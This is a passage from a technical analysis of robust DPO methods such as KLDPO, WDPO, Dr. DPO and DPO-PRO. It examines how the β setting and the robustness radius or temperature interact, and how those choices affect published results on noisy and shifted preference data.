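Weights also become equal as every loss approaches zero. Suppose two pairs have reward margins m of 5 and 8, which give losses of 0.0067 and 0.0003. At τ = 0.1, KLDPO gives the harder pair only 7 percent more weight than the easier one. The ordinary DPO factor σ(−m) already makes the harder pair's gradient coefficient 20 times as large, so the robust weight changes that ratio little.

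The weights differ by less than about 10 percent once the largest loss is below a tenth of the temperature τ. At τ = 1, every pair then needs a reward margin above 2.25, which at β = 0.1 is a log-ratio margin above 23 nats. At τ = 0.005 and β = 0.01, the log-ratio margins must exceed 760 nats. Fitting every pair could therefore plausibly explain nearly equal weights at a high temperature, but it is unlikely to explain them in the lowest-temperature runs of Xu and colleagues.

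When robust training becomes plain DPO for this reason, the maximum training loss is far below τ and the model ranks every training pair correctly. In KLDPO, a single wrongly ranked pair prevents this. A fixed radius also prevents it if the losses differ at all.

### Hard labels in DPO-PRO

DPO-PRO reduces to plain DPO for a different reason. Its adversary cannot shift a hard label, where the estimated preference probability q is 0 or 1. The usual chi-squared constraint would divide by zero at those values, so *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* rewrites it as (p − q)² ≤ ρq(1 − q), which forces p = q when the label is hard. On a dataset with one human label per pair, DPO-PRO is therefore plain DPO at every radius and throughout training.

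Very confident soft labels have nearly the same effect as labels of exactly 0 or 1. If a reward model scores one response 10 higher than another, the Bradley–Terry model gives q = 0.99995. At ρ = 0.1, the penalty coefficient √(ρq(1 − q)) is then 0.002, compared with 0.126 at q = 0.8. A developer who uses a reward model should therefore check the scale of its scores as well as the share of labels that are exactly 0 or 1.

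Smoothing hard labels by a small amount ε, as the paper suggests, restores the penalty but makes the radius partly redundant. When the model agrees with the label, the combination is equivalent to ordinary label smoothing with

ε + √(ρε(1 − ε)).

With ε = 0.05 and ρ = 0.1, this equals 0.119, and the optimal reward margin falls from 2.94 to 2.00. Raising ε to 0.119 without any robust method would give the same optimum for these pairs.

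With soft labels, DPO-PRO can differ from plain DPO even at the first step. The two possible labels then have equal losses, and the published rule breaks the tie by raising the probability that the response listed first in the dataset is the preferred one.

### Results on reweighted classifiers

Unequal weights do not guarantee a different final model either. Studies of classification found this before anyone applied robust optimization to DPO. DPO is also a form of classification, because the model predicts which of two responses the annotator preferred.

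Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, study ambiguity sets based on f-divergences, which include the KL divergence. They first prove that under the 0-1 loss, which counts errors, a classifier with a lower error rate on the training distribution also has a lower worst-case error rate, unless the worst case has already reached 100 percent. The adversary's best strategy is to add weight to the errors, so only their total probability matters.

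This applies to preference accuracy. Wu and colleagues report accuracies of 63.6 percent for plain DPO and 66.2 percent for Dr. DPO on Anthropic HH without added label flips. Within a KL radius of 0.05 nats, the worst-case accuracies are 48.1 and 50.9 percent. Selecting β or τ by worst-case preference accuracy would therefore lead to the same choice as selecting by ordinary accuracy on the same validation pairs.

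For training losses such as the logistic loss, Hu and colleagues assume access to the true training distribution and a model class containing every measurable function. Under these assumptions, the robust solution predicts the same class as the best ordinary classifier, at least wherever the worst-case distribution has nonzero probability. This agrees with the earlier result for KLDPO under the Bradley–Terry model, where robustness shrinks the margins but never changes their sign. Their theorem covers more divergences and losses, but it does not describe the size of the margins.

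The size matters more for a language model than for a classifier. Two policies can rank every pair identically and still write different text, because one has moved further from the reference model. The theorem also needs care in DPO, because a policy's margins have to add up across pairs. For three responses A, B and C to the same prompt, the margin of A over C must equal the margin of A over B plus the margin of B over C.

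Hu and colleagues also consider finite data and limited models, including neural networks. They show that any stationary point of the robust objective, where its gradient is zero, is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss, which reacts more strongly to high-loss examples. For KLDPO at a fixed temperature, this steeper loss is the α-loss described earlier. Robust training can therefore change the model in this setting, but they argue that the added sensitivity to outliers does more harm than good. That objection does not apply to Dr. DPO because it corresponds to a flatter loss.

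Their experiments used linear classifiers on eight datasets with a KL radius of 0.5. Robust training without further restrictions never had a lower average test error than ordinary training. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it raised the error from 10.0 to 11.5 percent. They also measured the error when an adversary could change only the shares of known subcategories. On the letter-recognition dataset, this error was 52.1 percent for ordinary training, 60.1 percent for unrestricted robust training, and 43.0 percent for training against shifts in the subcategory shares. However, training against these shifts raised the average error from 17.5 to 34.2 percent.

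Hu and colleagues conclude that developers should restrict the adversary to shifts they consider plausible. For preference data, the equivalent is to reweight known groups of annotators or prompts instead of individual pairs.

Longer training can also reduce the effect of example weights. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2019) found that fixed weights influenced deep networks early in training but had less effect in later epochs. L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters, and batch normalization restored some of the effect, but dropout did not.

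*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai et al., 2022) extends this to weights that change during training, as they do in distributionally robust optimization. (ERM, or empirical risk minimization, is ordinary training on the average loss.) The theory covers linear models and very wide neural networks that can fit all the training data, and it requires that no example's weight goes to zero. Under these conditions, reweighting leads to nearly the same model as ordinary training, even with regularization, if the regularization is too weak to affect the fit to the training data.

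A simple calculation explains the result for DPO. Suppose a log-linear policy can rank every training pair correctly. Once the reward margins are large, the loss is about exp(−m), so a pair with weight w contributes

w·exp(−m) = exp(−(m − log w)).

The weight acts as a fixed shift in the margin. A weight of 20 shifts it by 3.0, which is large when margins are near 1 but only 3 percent of a margin of 100. In the limit of large margins, the direction of the parameter change no longer depends on the weights.

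However, DPO runs are unlikely to reach that limit with plain gradient descent. Once a pair is well fitted, each further unit of reward margin multiplies the total training required by about 2.7. With hard labels, β does not stop the margins from growing, so it doesn't restore the effect of the weights the way L2 regularization can.

Reweighting the pairs can also leave the solution unchanged when the loss has a finite target. IPO's loss for a pair is zero at h = 1/(2β). If the model can meet this target for every pair, any positive weights give the same minimum. In a linear model that starts from the reference parameters, gradient descent with any fixed positive weights also reaches the same solution.

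Published DPO experiments mostly stop much earlier. Wu and colleagues trained for one epoch on Anthropic HH, and Xu and colleagues report KLDPO results after two epochs. These runs are closer to the phase where Byrd and Lipton found that weights matter.

Xu and colleagues' results suggest that KLDPO did not always reduce to plain DPO. On an instruction-following benchmark, their 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.75 with KLDPO at τ = 0.01 and 0.62 with plain DPO. Their 1-billion-parameter model scored 0.53 with KLDPO at τ = 0.1 and 0.48 with plain DPO.

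These gaps are consistent with how much the weights should vary. At β = 0.01, a spread of 1 nat in h makes the weights vary by about 50 percent at τ = 0.01 but only 5 percent at τ = 0.1. Model size also changed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of τ.

### Measuring whether the weights matter

Let p_i be the normalized weight of pair i in a batch of n. Two measures describe the weights alone:

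- the effective sample size, 1/Σp_i², which equals n for equal weights and approaches 1 when a single pair has all the weight;
- the KL divergence from equal weights, log n + Σp_i log p_i, which is the implied radius within the batch.

A third measure is the cosine similarity between the weighted gradient and the plain DPO gradient on the same batch, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. It takes one extra backward pass, so a developer might compute it only every few hundred steps. The weights must be computed over all pairs that contribute to the update, including those on other devices and in other accumulation steps.

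The next table gives these measures for KLDPO on the four earlier pairs. The cosine values hold if the gradients of h for the four pairs are equally long and at right angles to one another. In the case with two pairs per device, the two hardest pairs share a device.

| Case | Mean loss | Standard deviation of losses ÷ τ | Effective sample size | KL from equal weights (nats) | Cosine with plain DPO |
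|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step, any β and τ | 0.693 | 0 | 4.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| β = 0.01, τ = 1 | 0.670 | 0.055 | 3.99 | 0.0015 | 0.999 |
| β = 0.1, τ = 1 | 0.612 | 0.45 | 3.22 | 0.112 | 0.95 |
| β = 0.1, τ = 0.1 | 0.612 | 4.5 | 1.00 | 1.371 | 0.78 |
| β = 0.1, τ = 0.1, two pairs per device | 0.612 | 4.5 | 2.27 | 0.489 | 0.84 |
| β = 0.1, τ = 0.1, one pair per device | 0.612 | 4.5 | 4.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
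| β = 0.1, τ = 0.1, all reward margins raised by 7 | 0.001 | 0.009 | 4.00 | 0.00004 | 1.00 |

Four of the seven cases are almost identical to plain DPO, and the mean loss and the loss spread distinguish their causes. With one pair per device, the weights are equal even though the losses differ by several times τ, which indicates a normalization problem. After the reward margins rise by 7, the mean loss is close to zero. At β = 0.01 and τ = 1, the losses are still near 0.69 and their spread is small compared with τ.

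The cosine can be high even when the weights are extreme. At β = 0.1 and τ = 0.1, one pair has 99.8 percent of the weight, but the cosine is 0.78 because that pair already dominates the plain DPO gradient. The cosine would be 1 at any temperature if all four pairs moved the parameters in the same direction, and it can be below 0.78 when pairs move them in opposing directions.

An effective sample size of 90 in a batch of 100 can mean that the weights typically differ from their mean by about a third, or that Dr. DPO gives ten pairs zero weight and the rest equal weight. The lowest and highest weights distinguish the two cases. Small differences can also accumulate if Dr. DPO gives the same pairs slightly more weight at every step, so a cosine near 1 does not prove that the final models will match. To check, a developer can train one model with each method, using the same random seed and data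 order, and compare their margins on held-out pairs. A second plain DPO run with a different seed shows how much the margins vary by chance.

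## When does the combination learn too little?

Robust training learns too little when the model fails to pick up preferences that the training data clearly support. With β and a KL radius, this can happen because the margins shrink until the trained model hardly differs from the reference model, or because the weights concentrate on so few pairs that the rest of the data have no influence.

### Margins that shrink

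At the idealized optimum of KLDPO, the effective β is β(1 + 1/τ), so if a developer both raises β and lowers τ as precautions, the effects multiply. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 and lowering τ from 1 to 0.1 increases the effective β from 0.2 to 5.5. With 80 percent agreement among annotators, the log-ratio margin h falls from 6.9 nats to 0.25. If the reference model gives the two responses equal odds, the trained model favors the better one by only 56 to 44, and its KL divergence from the reference is 0.008 nats. Plain DPO at β = 0.5 would favor it by 94 to 6, and KLDPO with β = 0.1 and τ = 0.1 by 78 to 22.

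A fixed radius can stop learning completely. As noted earlier, all margins are zero at any β once the adversary can make both labels equally likely for every pair of responses, because no policy can then bring the worst-case loss below log 2. The smallest radius with this effect is

ρ = −log E[2√(p(1 − p))],

where p is the preference probability for a pair and the average runs over pairs. This gives the earlier thresholds of 0.02 nats for p = 0.6 and 0.22 nats for p = 0.8. If half the pairs have p = 0.6 and the other half p = 0.95, it gives 0.35 nats.

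### Weights that concentrate

In a batch of n equally weighted pairs, the KL divergence of any reweighting p_i is log n + Σp_i log p_i. The sum is at most zero, and is zero only when one pair has all the weight, so the divergence cannot exceed log n. Xu and colleagues trained their LLaMA models with an effective batch of 128, so their limit is 4.85 nats. They also restate an existing result that the optimal temperature is zero exactly when the radius ρ ≥ −log κ, where κ is the share of the data with the highest loss. With a single worst pair, κ = 1/128 and the threshold is also 4.85 nats. If four pairs tie for the highest loss, the threshold is log 32, or 3.47 nats. Increasing ρ above the threshold has no effect, because all the weight is already on the worst pair or pairs.

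Most of the damage occurs well below the limit. The next table shows the largest share that one of 128 pairs can receive at a given radius, and the effective sample size if the rest is split equally among the other 127.

| Radius (nats) | Largest share of one pair | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 128 |
| 0.01 | 2.3% | 124 |
| 0.17 | 10% | 61 |
| 1.74 | 50% | 4.0 |
| 4.04 | 90% | 1.2 |
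| 4.85 | 100% | 1 |

The limit depends on how many pairs the code normalizes the weights over. If it normalized them over all of the roughly 170,000 pairs in Anthropic HH, a radius of 4.85 nats would let the adversary discard all but the worst 1/128, or about 1,300 pairs.

A mislabelled pair may well have the highest loss. Suppose the model has learned a preference that gives 127 pairs a reward margin of 1 and one pair with a flipped label a margin of −1. Their losses are 0.313 and 1.313. KLDPO gives the flipped pair 2 percent of the weight at τ = 1, 54 percent at τ = 0.2 and 99.4 percent at τ = 0.1. If β were ten times smaller and the log-ratio margins stayed the same, the flipped pair would get only 2 percent of the weight at τ = 0.1.

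The result depends on whether the model can treat the flipped pair separately. If it can, it learns the wrong answer to that prompt, the loss on the pair drops, and the weight moves to the next-worst pair. If all 128 pairs concern the same preference and share one margin, the flipped pair pulls that margin down with about 470 times the combined force of the others at τ = 0.1. The pull stops at a margin of 0.44, whereas plain DPO would settle at 4.84. At a fixed radius of 1.74 nats, the adversary can give the flipped pair as much weight as the other 127 together. The best shared margin is then zero, so concentrating the weights has the same result as shrinking the margins.

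Even if only 1 percent of labels are wrong, 72 percent of batches of 128 contain at least one such pair.

### β in the published error bounds

Xu and colleagues bound the distance between the policy parameters that a robust method learns from n records and those it would learn from unlimited data. They assume a log-linear policy whose parameters have length at most B, which keeps h between −4B and 4B. Three quantities in the bounds depend on β or the temperature:

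- The curvature constant γ = β²·exp(4βB)/(1 + exp(4βB))² is the smallest second derivative of the DPO loss with respect to h in this range. When γ is small, the loss is nearly flat in places, and many different policies fit a sample almost equally well.
- The loss bound K = log(1 + exp(4βB)) is the largest loss that any pair can have. It grows with β.
- The factor exp(L/λ) appears only in the KLDPO bound. L is an upper bound on the loss, for which K will serve, and λ is the lowest temperature that the fixed-radius problem can select.

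Let c stand for the coverage constant, which measures how well the records cover all directions of the parameter space. (The paper writes it as λ, like the temperature.) With probability at least 1 − δ, the squared distance is then at most

K·√(8 log(2/δ)) / (γc√n) for WDPO.

The bound for KLDPO has λ_max·√exp(L/λ) in place of K, where λ_max is the highest temperature. For WDPO, β therefore enters through the ratio K/γ. With B = 1 it takes these values:

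| β | γ | K | K/γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.000025 | 0.71 | 28,500 |
| 0.1 | 0.0024 | 0.91 | 380 |
| 0.5 | 0.026 | 2.13 | 81 |
| 1 | 0.018 | 4.02 | 227 |
| 2 | 0.0013 | 8.00 | 5,970 |

The bound gives no reason to prefer one value of β if B grows in proportion to 1/β. With B fixed at 1, the ratio is smallest at a β of about 0.44, but h is limited to 4 nats, and at β = 0.01 a preference with 80 percent agreement requires 139 nats. To include the policy that fits this preference, B must be at least 0.35/β. If B grows in this way as β falls, βB stays constant, K does not change, and γ is proportional to β². The bound on the distance and the distance from the reference model to the optimum are then both proportional to 1/β, so the bound is the same fraction of what the model has to learn at every β.

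The exponential factor is easier to interpret. At a low temperature λ, the estimate depends on a few extreme losses, which are hard to determine from a sample. The published constant exaggerates this effect, however. At β = 0.01, B = 1 and λ = 0.005, the exponent L/λ is 143, so keeping the same bound would require about 10^62 times as much data as without the factor. Most of this exponent comes from the constant log 2 in every loss, which has no effect on the weights. The losses differ by at most 4βB, and a tighter proof could use this range instead of L, lowering the exponent to 8. (The proof relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which uses the squared range of exp(ℓ/λ), so both exponents should probably be twice as large.) The tighter factor depends on β/λ, the ratio that also governs the weights near the start of training.

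The bounds don't measure whether the robust optimum is worth reaching. The WDPO bound does not contain the radius. If the radius is so large that the robust optimum is the reference model, a run that learns nothing reaches that optimum exactly. The coverage assumption limits the radius indirectly, because c must hold for every distribution in the ambiguity set. If the set includes a distribution consisting of one pair, which covers only a single direction, then c is zero in any model with more than one parameter and the bound is infinite. Xu and colleagues describe the assumption as moderately restrictive.

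Their proof also has a gap. The concentration lemmas hold for a policy fixed in advance, but the proof applies them to the trained policy, which depends on the sample. The corresponding theorem in *TPO* includes the number of parameters, as expected from an argument that covers all policies at once. It also contains the radius for label shifts, ρ_S, in the term log(1 + exp(M)) + ρ_S·M, where M = 4βB if the features have length at most one. With β = 0.1 and B = 1, a radius of 0.1 raises this term by only 4 percent. The size of the smallest group matters more. If that group supplies a tenth of the records, the bound on the distance is about 1.8 times what it would be if the group supplied all of them.

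*Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026) proves faster rates for policies learned from logged decisions, including one for the KL divergence that holds at every radius. Its bounds assume that the analyst supplies the radius. The paper also notes that if the ambiguity set is centred on an incorrect estimate, the method hedges against the wrong neighbourhood. Systematically wrong labels would cause the same problem in preference training, and Dong lists them among the limitations of robust DPO.

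### Evidence that robust training needs regularization

The argument so far suggests that adding regularization to a robust method makes underfitting worse, but Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) found the opposite for large classifiers in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They used group DRO, which minimizes the highest average loss among groups defined in advance. Each task had a misleading cue. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear against water, and only 56 of 4,795 training images show one against land. In CelebA, the task is to identify celebrities' hair color, and few of the blond people are men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" are a misleading clue.

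They fine-tuned ResNet50 image models on the first two datasets and the language model BERT on the third. The table gives test accuracy on the worst group, in percent.

| Dataset | Regularization | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | standard | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds | strong L2 penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds | early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | standard | 41.1 | 41.1 |
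| CelebA | strong L2 penalty | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| CelebA | early stopping | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | standard | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI | early stopping | 66.0 | 77.7 |

With standard regularization, ordinary training and group DRO both fitted nearly every training example, so the worst group had almost no training loss left for group DRO to reduce. That group's low test accuracy came from poor generalization. Strong regularization prevented a perfect fit, so the model could fit some groups better only by fitting others worse. Ordinary training then fitted the smallest group poorly, while group DRO fitted it better. With early stopping, group DRO's average accuracy was only 0.6 to 2.8 points below that of ordinary training.

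The pattern has exceptions. On Waterbirds, group DRO was already 17 points better under standard regularization. On MultiNLI, only early stopping helped, not a stronger L2 penalty. The L2 penalties that worked elsewhere were 1,000 and 10,000 times the usual coefficient.

In the later theoretical work described above, Zhai and colleagues also conclude that weak regularization isn't enough to preserve the effect of changing weights. Later methods apply group DRO to preference data. Xu and colleagues describe one by Ramesh and colleagues (2024), which minimizes the worst-case weighted sum of DPO losses from separate preference datasets. *TPO* reduces to a form of group DRO when its radii for prompts and labels are zero.

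β is a poor substitute for the regularization that worked in these experiments. An L2 penalty or early stopping keeps the training losses away from zero. With one label per pair, the DPO loss can approach zero at any β, and a larger β lets it do so closer to the reference model. A reward margin of 5, which gives a loss of 0.007, requires 500 nats at β = 0.01 but only 10 nats at β = 0.5. If the length of training limits h to 20 nats, every loss stays above 0.59 at β = 0.01, while at β = 0.5 it can fall below 0.0001. In this respect the smaller β acts more like strong regularization, although τ must fall with it to keep the weights unequal.

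A large β may still improve generalization by keeping the model near a good reference. The experiments of Sagawa and colleagues can't show whether it does, because their L2 penalty pulls the parameters towards zero rather than towards the pretrained model. Early stopping is the more direct counterpart in DPO. Xu and colleagues stopped KLDPO after two epochs and describe this as regularization, but they don't compare it with longer runs, so it is unknown how much early stopping contributed to their results.

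### The charge of excessive conservatism

*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* argues that earlier robust versions of DPO are too conservative, because reducing the loss on very unlikely prompts or responses might slow improvement on the data the model actually sees. The paper describes its own method, DPO-PRO, as significantly less conservative.

The paper argues this point but does not measure it. It compares its method only with plain DPO and Dr. DPO, so it has no results for KLDPO or WDPO, the methods to which the criticism mainly applies. The noise-free experiments come closest to a test, because excessive caution should reduce performance when training and test preferences agree.

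On UltraFeedback without noise, DPO-PRO's win rate, as measured by a reward model, was 32.6 percent at its smallest radius and 27.2 percent at its largest, compared with 29.8 for plain DPO and 29.4 for Dr. DPO. When a language model judged the responses instead, all three DPO-PRO settings scored below both baselines. On the other task, writing reward functions for allocating health workers' phone calls, plain DPO won 55.0 percent of comparisons without noise, Dr. DPO 40.0 and DPO-PRO 35.3. If weaker performance without noise is a sign of conservatism, DPO-PRO was the most conservative of the three on this task. With a low level of label noise, however, DPO-PRO won 63.9 percent, against 54.8 for Dr. DPO and 45.0 for plain DPO.

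At low noise on UltraFeedback, the best DPO-PRO setting scores 27.8 percent in the paper's table, below plain DPO at 28.2 and Dr. DPO at 29.1. These results conflict with the further claim in the text that DPO-PRO beats the baselines at every noise level on the reward-model measures.

A literature search found no direct reply to the charge. The emotion experiments of Xu and colleagues give it some support, because plain DPO did best when the test preferences were close to the training preferences. Sagawa and colleagues make a similar criticism of broad ambiguity sets. They warn that a divergence ball can produce overly pessimistic models, so they chose known groups instead. Dong also notes that conservatism can reduce average utility. However, KLDPO only reweights recorded pairs, so the more specific danger is that a few pairs with high losses can take most of the weight.

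### Telling the causes apart

Two runs can learn equally little for different reasons. With 80 percent agreement, plain DPO at β = 1.1 and KLDPO at β = 0.1 and τ = 0.1 have the same idealized optimum, so they have the same KL divergence from the reference model and the same preference accuracy. But the unweighted training loss, computed with each run's own β, is 0.50 for plain DPO and 0.66 for KLDPO. The effective sample size in a batch of 128 also differs, at 128 for plain DPO and about 88 for KLDPO.

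Developers should log the unweighted loss as well as the robust one. In this example the weighted KLDPO loss is 0.69, which makes the model look untrained. A loss near 0.693 does not prove underfitting, because at a small β the model can move far from the reference while its reward margins remain small.

A large β can also lower the effective sample size early in training if τ is fixed. The direct test in the last row of the table is therefore to repeat the run with equal weights and the same β.

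| Symptom | β too large | Radius too large, or τ too small |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted training loss | Falls to the usual plain DPO level, often quickly | Stays well above that level, sometimes near 0.693 |
| KL from the reference model | Small | Small if margins shrink; unstable if a few pairs dominate |
| Effective sample size | Near the batch size late in training, unless τ is also small | Below the batch size; close to 1 near the log n limit |
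| In-distribution preference accuracy | About the same as at a smaller β, although the generated text hardly changes | About the same if margins only shrink; lower if mislabelled or unusual pairs dominate |
| Same β with equal weights | KL from the reference model stays small | KL from the reference model rises and the training loss falls |

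## What do the published experiments show about the two settings together?

Most published comparisons use the same β for robust DPO and plain DPO. They show what the robustness setting adds at that β, but not whether plain DPO with a larger β would have done as well. The table lists the main runs from four studies.

| Method | Model | Training data | β | Robustness setting | Choice of setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
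| Dr. DPO | Pythia-2.8B | Anthropic HH | 0.1 | β′ = 1 | Default |
| KLDPO | LLaMA 1B, 3B and 8B | HelpSteer2 prompts, labels from a reward model | 0.01 | τ = 0.005 to 0.1 | One or two values per model, no stated rule |
| WDPO | LLaMA 1B and 3B | Same as KLDPO | 0.01 | ρ₀ = 0.005 or 0.01 | One or two values per model, no stated rule |
| DPO-PRO | Phi-3-mini | UltraFeedback | 0.25 | ρ = 0.008, 0.03 or 0.1 | Results for all three |
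| Total-variation DPO | Gemma-2b-it | 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback | From earlier work | ρ = 0.1 to 1.0 | Results for all six |

In the first three studies, the researchers did not change β when they added robustness. Mandal and colleagues, who developed the total-variation method, took their hyperparameters from earlier work with minimal tuning, and only the radius varies in their robust DPO results.

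### Dr. DPO on noisy labels

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic HH for one epoch, then trained it for another epoch with each preference method. They randomly flipped up to 40 percent of the training labels. The table gives the percent preference accuracy on test pairs and includes rDPO, a variant of DPO that corrects the loss for an assumed rate of flipped labels.

| Flipped labels | Plain DPO | rDPO | Dr. DPO |
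|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.63 | 64.37 | 66.22 |
| 10% | 62.27 | 62.72 | 65.38 |
| 20% | 61.28 | 62.53 | 64.19 |
| 30% | 58.54 | 60.56 | 62.65 |
| 40% | 55.23 | 57.11 | 58.83 |

Dr. DPO beats plain DPO by 2.6 to 4.1 points at every noise level. Wu and colleagues attribute its lead on the original data to labels that were wrong before they flipped any. They point out that rDPO also does better on this dataset when it assumes 10 percent of labels are wrong.

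The result with 40 percent flipped labels comes closest to a comparison at equal KL divergence, with 7.96 nats for Dr. DPO and 8.32 for plain DPO. Dr. DPO therefore did not gain its 3.6 points of accuracy by moving further from the reference model. It stayed 0.36 nats closer, which is probably too small a difference to explain the gain. This is the best published evidence that a robustness setting can do something that β cannot, but it comes from a single β and has no error bars.

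The win rates, as judged by GPT-4, are harder to interpret because Dr. DPO's rose when labels were flipped. With 40 percent of labels flipped, it rose from 56.7 to 61.7 percent, while plain DPO's fell from 54.4 to 49.0 percent. Removing bad labels from training could at best restore performance on clean data, so it can't explain an improvement of five points. In a second evaluation, at temperature 0.7, Dr. DPO's win rate also rose with noise, from 53.6 to 56.7 percent, and plain DPO's barely changed. Either the win rate varies by several points between runs, or a model can do better on this measure by learning less from the labels. Training with a larger β would test the second explanation.

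Retuning β alone recovers part of Dr. DPO's advantage on the original labels. In the sweep described earlier, plain DPO at β = 0.15 closed 45 percent of the gap in win rate. DPO with an α-divergence in place of KL and a suitable β did better than Dr. DPO at its default settings. The comparison is uneven because Wu and colleagues tuned β for DPO but used the default for Dr. DPO.

Wu and colleagues also vary each setting separately:

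- They vary β with β′ fixed at 1, measuring reward on the IMDB film reviews and preference accuracy on HH. They report that Dr. DPO improves on plain DPO whatever the β, and conclude that it makes the choice of β less important.
- They vary β′ on HH at several noise levels. The best β′ falls as the share of flipped labels rises, as one would expect if a smaller β′ discards more of them.

No plot varies both settings. The sweep over β also changes the strength of the reweighting, since a fixed β′ has less effect at a smaller β. If Dr. DPO's advantage shrinks at a low β, one can't tell from this sweep whether robustness has become less useful or the reweighting has become weaker.

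Dr. DPO had a much larger lead on Reddit TL;DR, a dataset of post summaries, with β = 0.5 and β′ = 1. Its win rate was 62.4 percent against 45.1 for plain DPO when the models always chose the most likely next token, and 71.3 against 46.7 at a sampling temperature of 0.5. The higher β may be part of the reason. In the earlier example with four pairs, Dr. DPO at β′ = 1 gives the hardest pair 11 percent of the weight at β = 0.1 but only 0.3 percent at β = 0.5. Alternatively, β = 0.5 may have kept plain DPO too close to the reference model, while Dr. DPO could move further from it by lowering the effective β. Testing plain DPO at β = 0.1 or 0.2 would distinguish between these explanations, but Wu and colleagues report only β = 0.5 for this dataset.

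Dr. DPO helped less when the noise was in the text rather than the labels. When Wu and colleagues masked or replaced 5 to 15 percent of the tokens in HH, with β = 0.1 and β′ = 1, Dr. DPO's accuracy was 0.4 to 1.8 points higher than plain DPO's, a smaller lead than on the unaltered data. Its advantage therefore seems specific to wrong labels, the problem it was designed for.

They repeated the comparison with the larger LLaMA2-13B, where Dr. DPO had a win rate of 63.7 percent, rDPO 60.5 and plain DPO 59.1.

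### KLDPO and WDPO when preferences shift

Xu and colleagues directly tested a change in preferences between training and evaluation. In their emotion experiments, GPT-2 completed short texts, and a classifier scored how strongly each completion expressed each of five emotions. The training reward mixed anger and fear, with 10 percent of the weight on anger. The researchers generated two completions per prompt, labelled each pair according to the Bradley–Terry model and trained for 40 epochs at β = 0.1. They evaluated the models on other mixtures of the two emotions.

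Plain DPO did best near the training mixture and worsened as the evaluation shifted towards anger. KLDPO and WDPO were more stable and outperformed plain DPO under the shift.

A larger β would produce the same pattern. Suppose there are only two completions, one purely fearful and one purely angry, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. The training reward is then 0.9 for the fearful completion and 0.1 for the angry one. At the idealized optimum, the average rewards are as follows:

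| Model | Training mixture (10% anger) | Equal mixture | Reversed mixture (90% anger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Plain DPO, β = 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| KLDPO, β = 0.1, τ = 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

KLDPO is more stable than plain DPO at the same β and gets more than twice the reward on the reversed mixture. But it is identical to plain DPO at β = 0.5, and the reference model does better than both on the reversed mixture. A flatter curve is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless the comparison includes the reference model and plain DPO at several values of β.

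Real completions can express both emotions or neither, so KLDPO could in principle produce text that scores well on every mixture. If it did, it would beat plain DPO on the shifted mixtures at every β, but Xu and colleagues used only β = 0.1 in these runs.

In their second experiment, Xu and colleagues trained LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct for four epochs at β = 0.01. The labels came from ArmoRM, a reward model that scores qualities such as honesty and coherence separately. They trained on equal mixtures of two qualities and evaluated on five scores, three of which were not used in training. KLDPO and WDPO outperformed plain DPO on all five.

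Robust training normally gives up some performance on the training distribution to improve the worst case. An improvement on every score therefore suggests a problem with the plain DPO run. One possible cause is the low β. Another is the length of training, since plain DPO did best after two epochs in the leaderboard experiments with the same base model and β.

### The leaderboard scores

Xu and colleagues' largest experiment evaluated models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of six general benchmarks. ArmoRM scored ten responses to each HelpSteer2 prompt, and the best and worst formed a training pair. Training for KLDPO and WDPO stopped after two epochs, when plain DPO did best. This stopping point should favor plain DPO if it favors either side.

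The next table gives the scores on IFEval and MATH and the average over the other four benchmarks. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions about the form of its answer, and MATH consists of hard competition problems. The effective β is β(1 + 1/τ).

| Model | Method | Effective β | IFEval | MATH | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | Plain DPO | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.285 |
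| 1B | KLDPO, τ = 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.08 | 0.280 |
| 1B | KLDPO, τ = 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.280 |
| 1B | WDPO, ρ₀ = 0.01 | – | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.285 |
| 1B | WDPO, ρ₀ = 0.005 | – | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.280 |
| 3B | Plain DPO | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.338 |
| 3B | KLDPO, τ = 0.005 | 2.01 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.348 |
| 3B | WDPO, ρ₀ = 0.005 | – | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.340 |
| 8B | Plain DPO | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.390 |
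| 8B | KLDPO, τ = 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.388 |
| 8B | KLDPO, τ = 0.005 | 2.01 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.378 |

KLDPO's large gains are confined to IFEval and MATH, the two benchmarks where the model has to write out an answer. In the other four, the evaluation software compares the probabilities of fixed options. On one of these, MUSR, which tests reasoning about short stories, the 8B model's score fell from 0.44 with plain DPO to between 0.34 and 0.36 with KLDPO.

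Plain DPO appears to have damaged the larger model. After plain DPO, the 8B model solved 3 percent of the MATH problems and the 1B model solved 8 percent. On the hard algebra questions, they scored 4 and 14 percent. Because the 8B model did worse than a 1B model from the same family, it has probably either lost an ability it had before training or stopped writing answers in a form that the scoring software can recognize. Longer training did further harm, with the 8B model's IFEval score falling from 0.62 after two epochs of plain DPO to 0.53 after four.

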